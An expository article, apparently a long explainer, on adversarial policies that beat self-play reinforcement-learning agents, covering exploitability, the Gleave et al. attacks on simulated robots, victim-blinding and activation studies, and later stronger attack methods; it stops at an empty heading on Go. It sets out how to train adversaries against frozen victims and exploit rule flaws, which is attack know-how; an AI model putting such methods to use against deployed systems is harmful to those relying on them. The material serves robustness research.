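# Adversarial policies that defeat self-play reinforcement learning agents

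## What is an adversarial policy, and why was self-play expected to stop it?

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that a program learns by training against one particular opponent, and that succeeds by making that opponent blunder. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and in modern systems that rule is usually a neural network. Many of the strongest game-playing agents learned by self-play, or playing against themselves or their own earlier versions, and some of them beat the best human players.

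Agents trained by self-play can still lose reliably to opponents that play badly by any ordinary standard. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed this with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed it with KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The attacking agent is called the adversary, and the agent under attack is called the victim. The adversary makes only legal moves and cannot tamper with the victim's software. Its bad play matters to the definition because Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call it an attack if someone trained a stronger Go player than KataGo. They look for a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and that third player beats the adversary.

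### Equilibrium and exploitability

The usual model for such contests is the two-player Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward for each player, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after both players act. The game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Go and rock-paper-scissors both fit this model, though rock-paper-scissors lasts only one step.

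A best response to a policy is one that scores highest against it on average. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair forms a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium yields the same average score, called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium policy gets at least that value on average against any opponent.

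Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. Write $u(\pi',\pi)$ for the average score that an opponent playing $\pi'$ takes from an agent playing $\pi$, and $v^*$ for the value of the game to that opponent. Then

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi',\pi) - v^*.$$

If the two seats differ, as in Go, where Black moves first, researchers average the measure over both seats. The measure is zero exactly when the agent's policies for the two seats form a Nash equilibrium (*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, 2026).

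Take rock-paper-scissors with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a draw, and an agent that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent has three simple replies:

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

Mixing the replies cannot do better than the best of them, so the best response is to play paper every time. The value of the game is zero, so the agent's exploitability is 0.3 points a game. Against an agent that plays each move a third of the time, every reply wins as often as it loses, and exploitability is zero. This even mix is the equilibrium policy, but it only breaks even against the lopsided agent. An equilibrium policy protects a player against the worst opponent, and a player who wants to profit from another's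 mistakes has to depart from it.

The measure is also coarse. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess agent with one losing line is as exploitable as an agent that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also considering how much training it takes to learn how to beat the agent.

In naive self-play, each new version of an agent trains only to beat the latest one. If the first version of a rock-paper-scissors agent mostly plays rock, the second learns paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor, but any version that settles on a single move loses every game to the right reply. In a blog post that Inverse quoted, DeepMind's researchers described this as an agent "chasing its tail".

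The loop arises because the results are non-transitive. Paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper. No rating can put the three in order, so an agent that beats its previous version is not necessarily stronger overall.

### The case for expecting robustness

Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown introduced in 1951, is a remedy for this loop. Each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average behaviour over all past rounds, not just to the latest version, so an agent that has often played rock keeps facing opponents prepared for rock. As Heinrich and Silver (2016) recount in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They add that rational agents in self-play could only hope to settle on such equilibria. An idealized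 version of self-play therefore provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

There was also a practical reason to expect self-play to help, since the agent spends its whole training facing an opponent that is trying to beat it. Makers of image classifiers have to add attacks to the training data, which is a somewhat effective defense but takes a lot of computation. Self-play generates attacks as part of normal training, so any easy trick should turn up and soon stop working. Wang and colleagues knew that KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play in Go is out of reach, but they expected self-play to have already found and fixed the ones that were easy to discover.

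Another reason to trust self-play in Go was that players alternate turns and see the whole board, so a perfect player doesn't need to randomize and the rules don't force learning to go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, players move simultaneously and any predictable player loses. Self-play had also produced systems that beat world champions at Go and a professional team at the video game Dota 2, as Gleave (2020) noted in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, while acknowledging that self-play may not converge.

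### Known doubts

Unlike the idealized procedure, practical systems find only approximate best responses, stop training after a finite time, and usually deploy the last network instead of an average over all of them. Researchers had published doubts about the effects of these differences before anyone had attacked a self-play agent with an adversarial policy.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents together in several runs that differed only in the random seed, then paired agents from different runs. On the smallest map of a laser-tag game, agents paired across runs earned 34% less reward than agents that had trained together, and on the largest map they earned 72% less, because the agents had adapted to their training partners' habits. In two other games, gathering apples and reaching a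 destination, the loss was 2% or less, presumably because those tasks need little coordination. This evidence bears only indirectly on self-play, since these were separate agents learning side by side, and Gleave and colleagues observe that the robots they attacked could beat a range of opponents and were not tied to one partner in this way.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) raised a more direct objection in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ such that the result between agents $v$ and $w$ is $f(v)-f(w)$. In such a game, an agent that improves against its latest version improves against everyone. In a cyclic game, each agent's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game in a broad class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.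 Self-play relies on the cyclic part being negligible. Where it is large, a long series of local improvements can add up to no overall improvement.

They tested this on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas. The higher bid takes each area, and whoever takes more areas wins. Given equal compute, the final agent from self-play came last among four training methods. But when they kept every agent that self-play had produced and evaluated them as a group, the group slightly outperformed two of the other three methods. At least in Blotto, much of self-play's poor result came from discarding the earlier versions.

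Heinrich and Silver found similar warning signs in poker. On a six-card version of the game, common reinforcement-learning methods diverged, while a neural-network form of fictitious play approached an equilibrium.

More recent evidence is more favourable to ordinary self-play. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) accept that naive self-play can produce a maximally exploitable policy. They ran more than 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Methods based on fictitious play and its relatives failed to outperform standard policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a network directly to favour actions that led to good results. Those algorithms needed careful tuning, with terms that keep the policy somewhat random and limit how far it moves in one step. Self-play therefore does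 not necessarily make an agent highly exploitable. However, four of the five games are hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex on three-by-three boards, the fifth is a dice game, and nobody can compute exploitability exactly for full-size Go.

### Do real games become more transitive at the top?

One reply to the doubters was that rock-paper-scissors and Blotto are unrepresentative. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of non-transitivity at that skill level. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrow again near the tip. On this view, early self-play might well cycle among strategies,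 but a population of agents that becomes skilled enough escapes most of these cycles.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle is wide in Go by showing that the game contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each of which beats the next, with the last beating the first. The construction is artificial, and its strategies are weak. Each strategy encodes a serial number in the placement of its first stones, reads the opponent's number in the same way, and then looks up in a fixed list whether to win or resign.

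The narrow tip is a hypothesis supported by experiments. For each game, the experiments sampled about a thousand players, mostly by running standard search programs at different depths, and measured how much players at each level beat one another in cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The cycles did shrink towards the top, but the Go board was only three by three, and even there some cycles remained among the strongest players. A sample of general-purpose search programs is also unlikely to include a player built to beat one specific opponent. According to the paper, learning algorithms, unlike people, may also stumble on weak strategies that happen to satisfy a training goal, so cycles could be a bigger problem for them than for humans.

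If the hypothesis also held for trained networks, contests involving KataGo should be almost entirely transitive. But Wang and colleagues found that most amateurs can beat the adversary that beats KataGo.

### An attacker who can only act

Before this work, most research on fooling neural networks concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so that the network makes a mistake. In the standard case, the attacker changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier then mislabels the photograph. Reinforcement-learning agents that take images as input have the same weakness. In these studies, the attacker edits the agent's input directly.

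Outside the laboratory, few attackers can directly alter what a victim observes. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Other drivers and pedestrians can affect what its camera records only by moving about in the street; they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange, where other traders' programs will see them, but cannot rewrite anyone else's orders. An adversarial policy is likewise limited to misleading the victim through its own actions in the environment they share.

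Some attacks fall in between. In 2022 Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues made KataGo play poorly at low search settings by adding two well-chosen moves to a board. Wang and colleagues object that this attacker can dictate its opponent's moves, so it could simply make the opponent resign.

The method for finding an adversarial policy rests on holding the victim fixed. Let $\alpha$ stand for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim, and let $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ be the probability that the game passes from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the two take actions $a_\alpha$ and $a_\nu$. If the victim learns too, the adversary faces a moving target. If the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ stays frozen, its action is just one more random event with fixed odds, and one can average over it:

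$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

The victim has vanished from the left-hand side. The reward allows the same treatment, and what remains is a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem for which reinforcement learning has well-tried algorithms. The adversary looks for the policy with the largest expected sum

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\alpha^{(t)},$$

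where $R_\alpha^{(t)}$ is its reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. In the rock-paper-scissors example, freezing the lopsided agent leaves a choice among three actions worth −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The adversary needs no game theory to pick the second.

It is realistic to assume that the victim's policy is fixed. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop training it, so that they don't introduce new faults. This also lets an attacker train against the system indefinitely without the system adapting.

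Whatever policy $\alpha$ the training produces, it cannot do better against the victim than the best response does. So

$$u(\alpha,\pi_\nu) - v^* \;\le\; \max_{\alpha'} u(\alpha',\pi_\nu) - v^* = \text{expl}(\pi_\nu),$$

and every adversary gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let the players swap seats, so that the value is one half. An adversary that wins 90% of a large number of games then shows an exploitability of about 0.4 at the least, where 0.5 is the maximum. The inequality runs one way only. An attack that fails proves little about the victim, since a longer or cleverer search might have succeeded.

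For large games, only a bound of this kind is possible, because an exact calculation must cover the whole tree of possible games. That is barely feasible for a simple form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about $10^{170}$. In small games, the bound can be checked against the exact value. Timbers and colleagues trained neural networks to exploit agents whose exact exploitability they knew, and recovered between 86% and 97% of it in a small poker game and a dice game. Testing an agent against strong general opponents reveals much less of its exploitability. In the poker game, a near-equilibrium program won 0.72 a game from one learned agent, while an opponent trained to exploit that agent won about 2.2.

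Attacks also differ in how much of the victim the attacker can see. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the victim's actions. Gleave and colleagues assumed unlimited access of this kind. The main Go experiments assumed gray-box access, which lets the attacker feed the victim's network any input and read the output, but not see its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least gray-box access. The adversary can use it to plan ahead by checking how the victim's network would respond to positions that have not yet arisen. White-box access also includes the weights.

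### Go, and the programs that play it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a grid that is normally 19 lines by 19. Stones do not move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they remove the whole group from the board.

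A group can become permanently safe by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can capture a group with only one eye by filling every liberty outside it and then playing inside the eye, which takes the last liberty. This fails against two eyes because a stone played in either one, while the other is open, would have no liberties and capture nothing. Players call a group with two eyes alive, and a group that cannot avoid capture dead. Much of the skill in Go is judging early which groups will live. When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the outcome often depends on which has more liberties.

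A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side then counts its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its stones surround. White receives a fixed bonus for moving second, 6.5 points in the KataGo experiments. Human players usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, omit this step, so a stray enemy stone left in a region can spoil that region's points even if the stone is hopeless. Wang and colleagues used a version with one change, which removes enemy stones from areas held by pass-alive groups. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn.

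KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. One can treat them as a policy network and a value network that share most of their parts.

To choose a move, the program usually combines the two in a Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each round starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree. When the program is to move at a position $x$, the walk goes to the next position $c$ with the highest

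$$\bar{V}(c) + k\,p(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average value estimate for $c$ and the positions after it in the tree, $p(c)$ is the probability that the policy head gives to the move, $S$ is the number of positions in the tree from a given point on, and $k$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has seldom tried. At the opponent's turns, the search instead favours moves that are worst for the program. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and the value head evaluates it. After a set number of rounds, the program chooses a move based on how much it searched each one, normally playing one of the most searched.

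The usual measure of how much a Go program searches is the number of visits, meaning the number of positions it examines before each move. With one visit, the program does no search and takes its move directly from the policy head. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

During training, the program plays games against itself using search. The policy head is trained to reproduce the moves the search selected, and the value head is trained to predict the winner, so the search in the next round of games starts from better estimates. When the trained program plays, search can override the network's initial evaluation of a position, but the network also guides the search. A move to which the policy head gives almost no probability receives few or no visits, and if the value head misjudges the positions that follow it, more visits will be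 slow to correct the error.

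## How did opponents that never stand up beat simulated robots?

The victims in the Berkeley study were simulated robots that another team had trained. Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had built a set of two-player contests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, and in 2018 they released the networks trained to play them. Gleave and colleagues attacked those networks without changing them. Gleave later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that this seemed fairer, because no one could blame the results on mistakes in the Berkeley team's own training.

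### The games and the attack

Each player controls a jointed body. At every timestep, its network receives the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, along with the positions of its opponent's joints, and chooses how to move. If neither player has won when time runs out, the game is a draw. The study used four games:

| Game | How a player wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner wins by crossing a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails | 1 runner |
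| Kick and Defend | The kicker wins by scoring a penalty, and the goalie wins otherwise if it stays near the goal | 3 kickers |
| Sumo Humans | A wrestler wins by staying up after the other has fallen | 3 wrestlers |
| Sumo Ants | The same contest between four-legged bodies | 4 wrestlers |

The robots in the first three games are humanoid. Under OpenAI's rules, a sumo match was a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues instead gave the win to the player still standing, so attacks could succeed without contact.

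The victims had trained in pairs for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. Each agent played against random old versions of its opponent to avoid the rock-paper-scissors cycles of naive self-play. The OpenAI team had also pushed one of the robots with random forces and found it hard to unbalance. Gleave thought the team had evaluated its agents very well by the standards of the field.

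To train an adversary, Gleave and colleagues froze a victim and ran Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy-gradient algorithm that OpenAI had used for the victims. PPO plays a batch of games, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and adjusts the network to maximize the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

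Here $A_t$ is the estimate for the action at step $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, as in this study, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further, so the policy changes in small steps.

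The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive if it won and negative if it lost or drew. It got no separate reward for standing, blocking, wrestling or confusing the victim. The victims had received additional rewards during games early in their own training, but the adversary started from a random network without that help. In You Shall Not Pass, a player that moves at random wins less than 1% of its games, so at first the adversary had very few wins to learn from. Gleave told Filan that he had expected the method to fail, and that his co-author Michael Dennis was stubborn enough to keep trying.

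Training lasted 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the training any victim had received, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. The team trained five adversaries against each victim from different random starting points, kept the best one, and scored it over 1,000 games.

In the two games with unequal roles, the adversary always played the defending side. Gleave told Filan that early experiments had worked slightly better that way. A goalie wins by default if the kicker malfunctions, but an adversarial kicker would have to make the goalie fail and then score. He suspected that such a kicker exists but would be harder to find.

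### What the adversaries did

For each humanoid game, the table gives the result against the median victim, ranked by the adversary's lead over normal opponents. You Shall Not Pass had only one victim. The figures for the other two games come from slides Gleave and colleagues prepared for a talk.

| Game | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
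| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker drops to the ground at the start, ends up in a contorted position and never gets up. The runner only needs to get past it, but usually falls over without touching it. The adversarial goalie also lies on the ground, wriggling its limbs, and doesn't try to stop the ball. The kicker still fails to score and sometimes falls. The adversarial goalie improves on a normal one by less than the blocker does, partly because the kicker already failed four times out of five against a normal goalie.

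The adversary can't win by falling over in Sumo Humans, because a wrestler that falls loses at once. It learned instead to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. It won 87% of games against the first victim, 63% against the second and 44% against the third. Elsewhere in the paper, Gleave and colleagues give 62% and 45% for the last two, a difference well within the sampling error of 1,000 games. The first victim fell over while trying to tackle the adversary 88% of the time. Normal opponents did better than the adversary against the second and third victims. In Sumo Ants, the adversary won at most 12% of games against any of the four victims.

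The attack clearly outperformed ordinary play in the two games where the adversarial opponents never stand up. It had mixed success in a third game and failed in the fourth.

### Blinding the victim

An opponent lying on the ground might win by physically getting in the victim's way, or because the sight of it makes the victim's network choose bad actions. To separate these explanations, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" copy of each victim. They left the network unchanged but fixed the part of its input that gave the opponent's position at a typical value from the start of a game. The masked victim could still sense its own body and trip over an obstacle, but it couldn't see what its opponent was doing.

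The percentages below are the blocker's wins in You Shall Not Pass:

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A runner whose view of its opponent is masked does worse against a normal blocker but wins 99% of games against the adversary. If the adversary won by obstruction, it would have stopped the masked runner too, so in this game it must win by affecting what the runner sees.

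The results are also non-transitive. The adversary does 39 percentage points better than the normal blocker against the runner that can see, but 77 points worse against the masked runner, so no single rating could rank these players. Gleave and colleagues found this surprising in games that resemble human sports, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs.

It is also odd that the runner did better with less information. An ideal Bayesian reasoner never expects to do worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever is not useful. But the runner's network kept responding to the position of its opponent's limbs, which had been useful in self-play, even when the opponent was no threat.

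Gleave offered Filan his best guess at how this happens. If the direction a goalie faces usually predicts which way it will dive, a kicker trained by self-play may learn to step the other way. That response is sensible when the goalie is in a normal stance, but if the goalie twists its limbs into an extreme position, the response could be so large that the kicker loses its balance. Gleave stressed that this was only a guess and that nobody really understood the mechanism, which no one had traced inside a network.

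Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games, but a later replication only partly supports this. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained their own adversaries with the Berkeley method and blinded the victims by setting the opponent's position to zero. The share of games that the victim won or drew rose from 48% to 97% in You Shall Not Pass and from 45% to 97% in Kick and Defend. It rose only from 65% to 68% in Sumo Humans and from 91% to 95% in Sumo Ants.

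The kneeling wrestler may therefore owe much of its success to being low and stable. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), which presents a later attack on the same games, explains that a kneeling adversary stays in the ring and may be harder to knock down. Kneeling would then be a limited but sound way to wrestle, which would explain why blinding the victim changes so little. The case that adversaries win by confusing their victims is strong in You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, but weak in sumo.

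### Why an unfamiliar opponent is not enough

The victims had never trained against an opponent that lay writhing on the ground. Neural networks often do badly on inputs unlike their training data, so perhaps any sufficiently strange opponent would have beaten them. Gleave and colleagues tested this with two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force and went limp.

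In You Shall Not Pass, a limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of its games. The limp blocker is the most informative comparison because it ends up on the ground just as the adversary does. Gleave told Filan that random play looks much like the adversary's to a human viewer. Falling down therefore isn't enough to defeat the runner, and the adversary must be doing something more specific that it found through training.

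In Kick and Defend, the same two opponents won between 30% and 50% of games as goalies, without doing anything useful. Only the rest of the adversary's 93% win rate therefore needs a special explanation. These kickers were either unreliable to begin with or somewhat easily disrupted.

Both opponents also won less than 1% of sumo games, which Gleave and colleagues count as further evidence that the victims can cope with strange behaviour. This evidence is weak for the humanoids, because a humanoid needs constant control to stay upright. One that goes limp will fall and lose under the rules, however the victim responds.

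### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also examined the victims' activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its action. They recorded 128 of these numbers at each timestep, built a statistical model of the victim's activations against a normal opponent, and measured how well activations from other games fitted that model.

The model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a blend of several bell-shaped clouds. It assigns a list of activations $x$ the probability density

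$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where each of the 20 clouds has its own centre $\mu_k$, its own shape $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$ for its share of the data. A low density means that the network is in a state it seldom or never enters against the normal opponent. The team fitted the model to games against one normal opponent, held back some of that data as a check, and then scored 20,000 timesteps of play against each of the others.

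The victim's network activations were less likely against the adversary than against any other opponent. In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, its activations against other normal opponents were almost as likely as those in the held-out data. This fits the idea that the adversary pushes the victim's network into states unlike those it reached in training.

However, unusual activations don't explain why the victim loses. According to the paper, random play produced activations only slightly more likely than the adversary's, although Gleave told Filan the gap was large. Yet random play almost never beats the runner. In Sumo Humans, two normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those from random play. Unusual activations therefore often accompany a successful attack but also occur without one, so an alarm that went off at every unlikely activation would also go off for some normal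 opponents.

The team also used t-SNE, which plots each list of 128 numbers as a dot on a flat map, placing similar lists close together where possible. On the map for one of the kickers, the dots from games against the adversary lie apart from those for random and normal opponents, which is consistent with the mixture model. The adversary's dots are also the most scattered, and those for normal opponents the least. This difference in scatter is only suggestive, because t-SNE is much better at preserving which points are neighbours than how far apart they are, and the team chose the setting that gave the clearest picture.

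### Do more joints make a victim easier to fool?

Image classifiers tend to be easier to fool when their inputs contain more numbers for an attacker to change. Gleave and colleagues expected the same of adversarial policies. In these games, the adversary controls only the part of the victim's input that describes the adversary's own joints, which is 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. Under the same sumo rules, the adversary won 44% to 87% of games as a humanoid and at most 12% as an ant.

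Two types of body are very weak evidence for a general rule, and these two differ in more than the number of joints. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that ants are more stable. They have four legs and a low centre of mass, and they can stand without actively balancing. A humanoid has to balance all the time, so one bad step can bring it down. Ant victims may be just as easy to confuse but much harder to topple, which would explain the low win rate in Sumo Ants. Filan suggested a match between an adversarial ant and a humanoid victim, which would begin to separate the two effects. Gleave liked the idea, but OpenAI had not trained agents for that pairing.

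Counting joints also ignores how an adversary can influence its victim over time. All the victims except the runner in You Shall Not Pass have networks with memory, so a whole sequence of the adversary's positions can affect them. Filan raised this point, and Gleave agreed, mentioning early experiments with rock-paper-scissors in which the victim remembers all previous moves. Each move is one of only three, but there are very many possible histories of moves. It remains plausible that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of their input, but the robot experiments hardly test this.

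### What self-play had missed

Replacing the blocker that trained alongside the runner with the adversary raised the blocker's win rate from 47% to 86%. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, so this 39-point gain also shows that self-play had ended far from equilibrium.

In sumo, where both sides have the same task, the adversary's 87% win rate against the first wrestler means that wrestler's exploitability is at least 0.37 out of a possible 0.5. For the second wrestler, another of OpenAI's own wrestlers provides a better bound than the adversary does, because it won 71% of their games while playing normally.

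Longer training of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem. Gleave told Filan that the team had also trained an adversary starting from one of the normal opponents instead of a random network. That opponent already won many of its games, but it did not improve further. The players had reached a local equilibrium, in which no small change to either policy helps. A very different policy could still win, and an adversary trained from scratch has some chance of finding one.

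Gleave suggested that self-play can get stuck in this way because agents such as the runner and the blocker train only against versions of each other. They can share a weakness that goes uncorrected because neither exploits it. In ordinary self-play, an agent also trains only briefly against each version of its opponent before both change. The attack spends 20 million timesteps on one fixed victim, which brings it closer to the true best response that fictitious play calls for. Gleave suspected that his method had missed other adversaries, because few changes to a random network will produce one that can beat a competent victim.

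### Later attacks on the same robots

Later work lowered the estimate of how reliably the original attack succeeds. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran it eight times in You Shall Not Pass and got an average win rate of just over 50%, compared with the 86% originally reported. They attribute the difference to the choice of starting conditions, to which reinforcement learning is known to be sensitive. Gleave and colleagues had reported the best of five runs, which would also raise the figure. The best run matters to an attacker, or to anyone who wants a lower bound on exploitability, because one successful adversary is enough. But the average is a better guide to what a single attempt will produce, and it is barely higher than a normal blocker's win rate.

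Wu and colleagues argue that plain PPO gives the adversary too little guidance, since the algorithm was not designed to look for an opponent's weak points. They added a second goal to the training, which is to maximize

$$\lVert \hat a_\nu - a_\nu \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat o_\nu - o_\nu \rVert_1 .$$

Here $a_\nu$ and $o_\nu$ are the victim's next action and observation in a recorded game, and $\hat a_\nu$ and $\hat o_\nu$ are what they would be if the adversary had followed its updated policy. The vertical bars denote the sum of absolute differences. The adversary is thus rewarded for a large change in what the victim does and penalized for any change in what the victim sees. To predict $\hat a_\nu$ and $\hat o_\nu$, the attacker trains two extra networks, one that imitates the victim and one that imitates the game. Unlike the Berkeley attack, this method requires knowing what the victim observes.

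Wu and colleagues gave the added term more weight when the victim's action depended heavily on the adversary's position. They estimated this dependence from how sensitive the imitation network's output was to each of its inputs. This weighting raised the average win rate to about 60%, while a constant weight left it near 50% and random weights lowered it to about 40%. The timing of the interference therefore seems to matter. Their method also reached a 50% win rate after 11 million timesteps, compared with about 20 million for the original attack.

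Guo and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, changed the adversary's goal. The original attack maximizes the adversary's expected reward, $V^\alpha$, on the assumption that this will reduce the victim's expected reward, $V^\nu$, by the same amount. But the games are not strictly zero-sum, because both players may be penalized for a draw and may earn rewards during play. Guo and colleagues therefore maximized the difference $V^\alpha - V^\nu$. They acknowledge that their method has no theoretical advantage in a strictly zero-sum game, where $V^\nu = -V^\alpha$ and the difference is $2V^\alpha$, so the two attacks have the same goal. In their own experiments with You Shall Not Pass, the runner won 26% of games against the new adversary, compared with 48% against one trained by the original method.

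In Sumo Ants, the new goal led the adversary to force draws by throwing itself out of the ring. Guo and colleagues used OpenAI's rule that a match is a draw if a player falls out before touching its opponent. The adversary rarely won, but about three quarters of its games appear to have ended in draws, and the victim won only about 12%. Blinding the victim made almost no difference. The adversary was exploiting a flaw in the rules, not in the victim's network, and would have lost those games under the Berkeley study's rules.

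More recent work has automated reward design. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write four candidate reward functions for a given game. They trained an adversary briefly on each and had the model pick the best from the training records. The model then wrote four new candidates based on that one, and four rounds of this process were enough.

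They then looked for critical moments, when a mistake by the victim does the most damage. They trained a separate policy to choose when to replace the victim's action with a random one, and limited how often it could do so. Random actions at the moments it chose raised the victim's failure rate in You Shall Not Pass from 52% to 79%, whereas the same number at arbitrary moments raised it only to 57%. In a last stage of training, the adversary received a bonus much like the extra term of Wu and colleagues, but only at critical moments. Finding those moments requires a copy of the victim whose actions the attacker can override, so this attack also needs more access than the original.

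Jiang and colleagues compared the methods in three of the robot games. The figures are the adversary's success rates:

| Attack | Sumo Humans | You Shall Not Pass | Kick and Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 37% | 51% | 68% |
| The same, with critical moments | 43% | 57% | 75% |
| Guo and colleagues | 51% | 74% | 80% |
| The same, with critical moments | 59% | 79% | 86% |
| Rewards written by GPT-4o | 60% | 80% | 87% |
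| The same, with critical moments | 65% | 85% | 91% |

Critical moments add between four and eight percentage points to every method, but the choice of reward matters more. The result for the original attack in You Shall Not Pass agrees with the average that Wu and colleagues found. The bottom row is close to the results of the best of five runs against the median victims in the Berkeley study, which were 63%, 86% and 93%. In these games, six years of improvements seem to have made strong adversaries easier to obtain, but not much stronger than the best early ones.

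The higher win rates in sumo may come partly from better play. The reward that GPT-4o wrote for Sumo Humans gives credit for standing tall and steady, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, so an adversary trained on it learns to wrestle. If it wins more often because it wrestles better, its wins are weaker evidence that a player with no ordinary skill can beat a competent one, which is what made the original result striking.

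Some researchers have used the same methods to build sturdier robots. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains a humanoid's motion policy alongside an attacker whose goal is a difference in expected rewards, similar to the goal Guo and colleagues used. The paper's reason for this choice is that an attacker trained in a strictly zero-sum contest may stop improving, and the robot then learns to resist only weak attacks.

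Gleave and colleagues acknowledged in their slides that they had tested only one set of games, only victims trained by self-play, and only a setting in which the adversary's actions translate quite simply into what the victim observes. Gleave also told Filan that the robots were good kickers but not world-class players. He suspected that the attack would work even on the neural network of a program as strong as AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go player. But he expected it to become much harder if the program also used tree search, because the adversary would have to keep fooling the network even after the search had played out the consequences of a bad move.

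## How was a superhuman Go program beaten?

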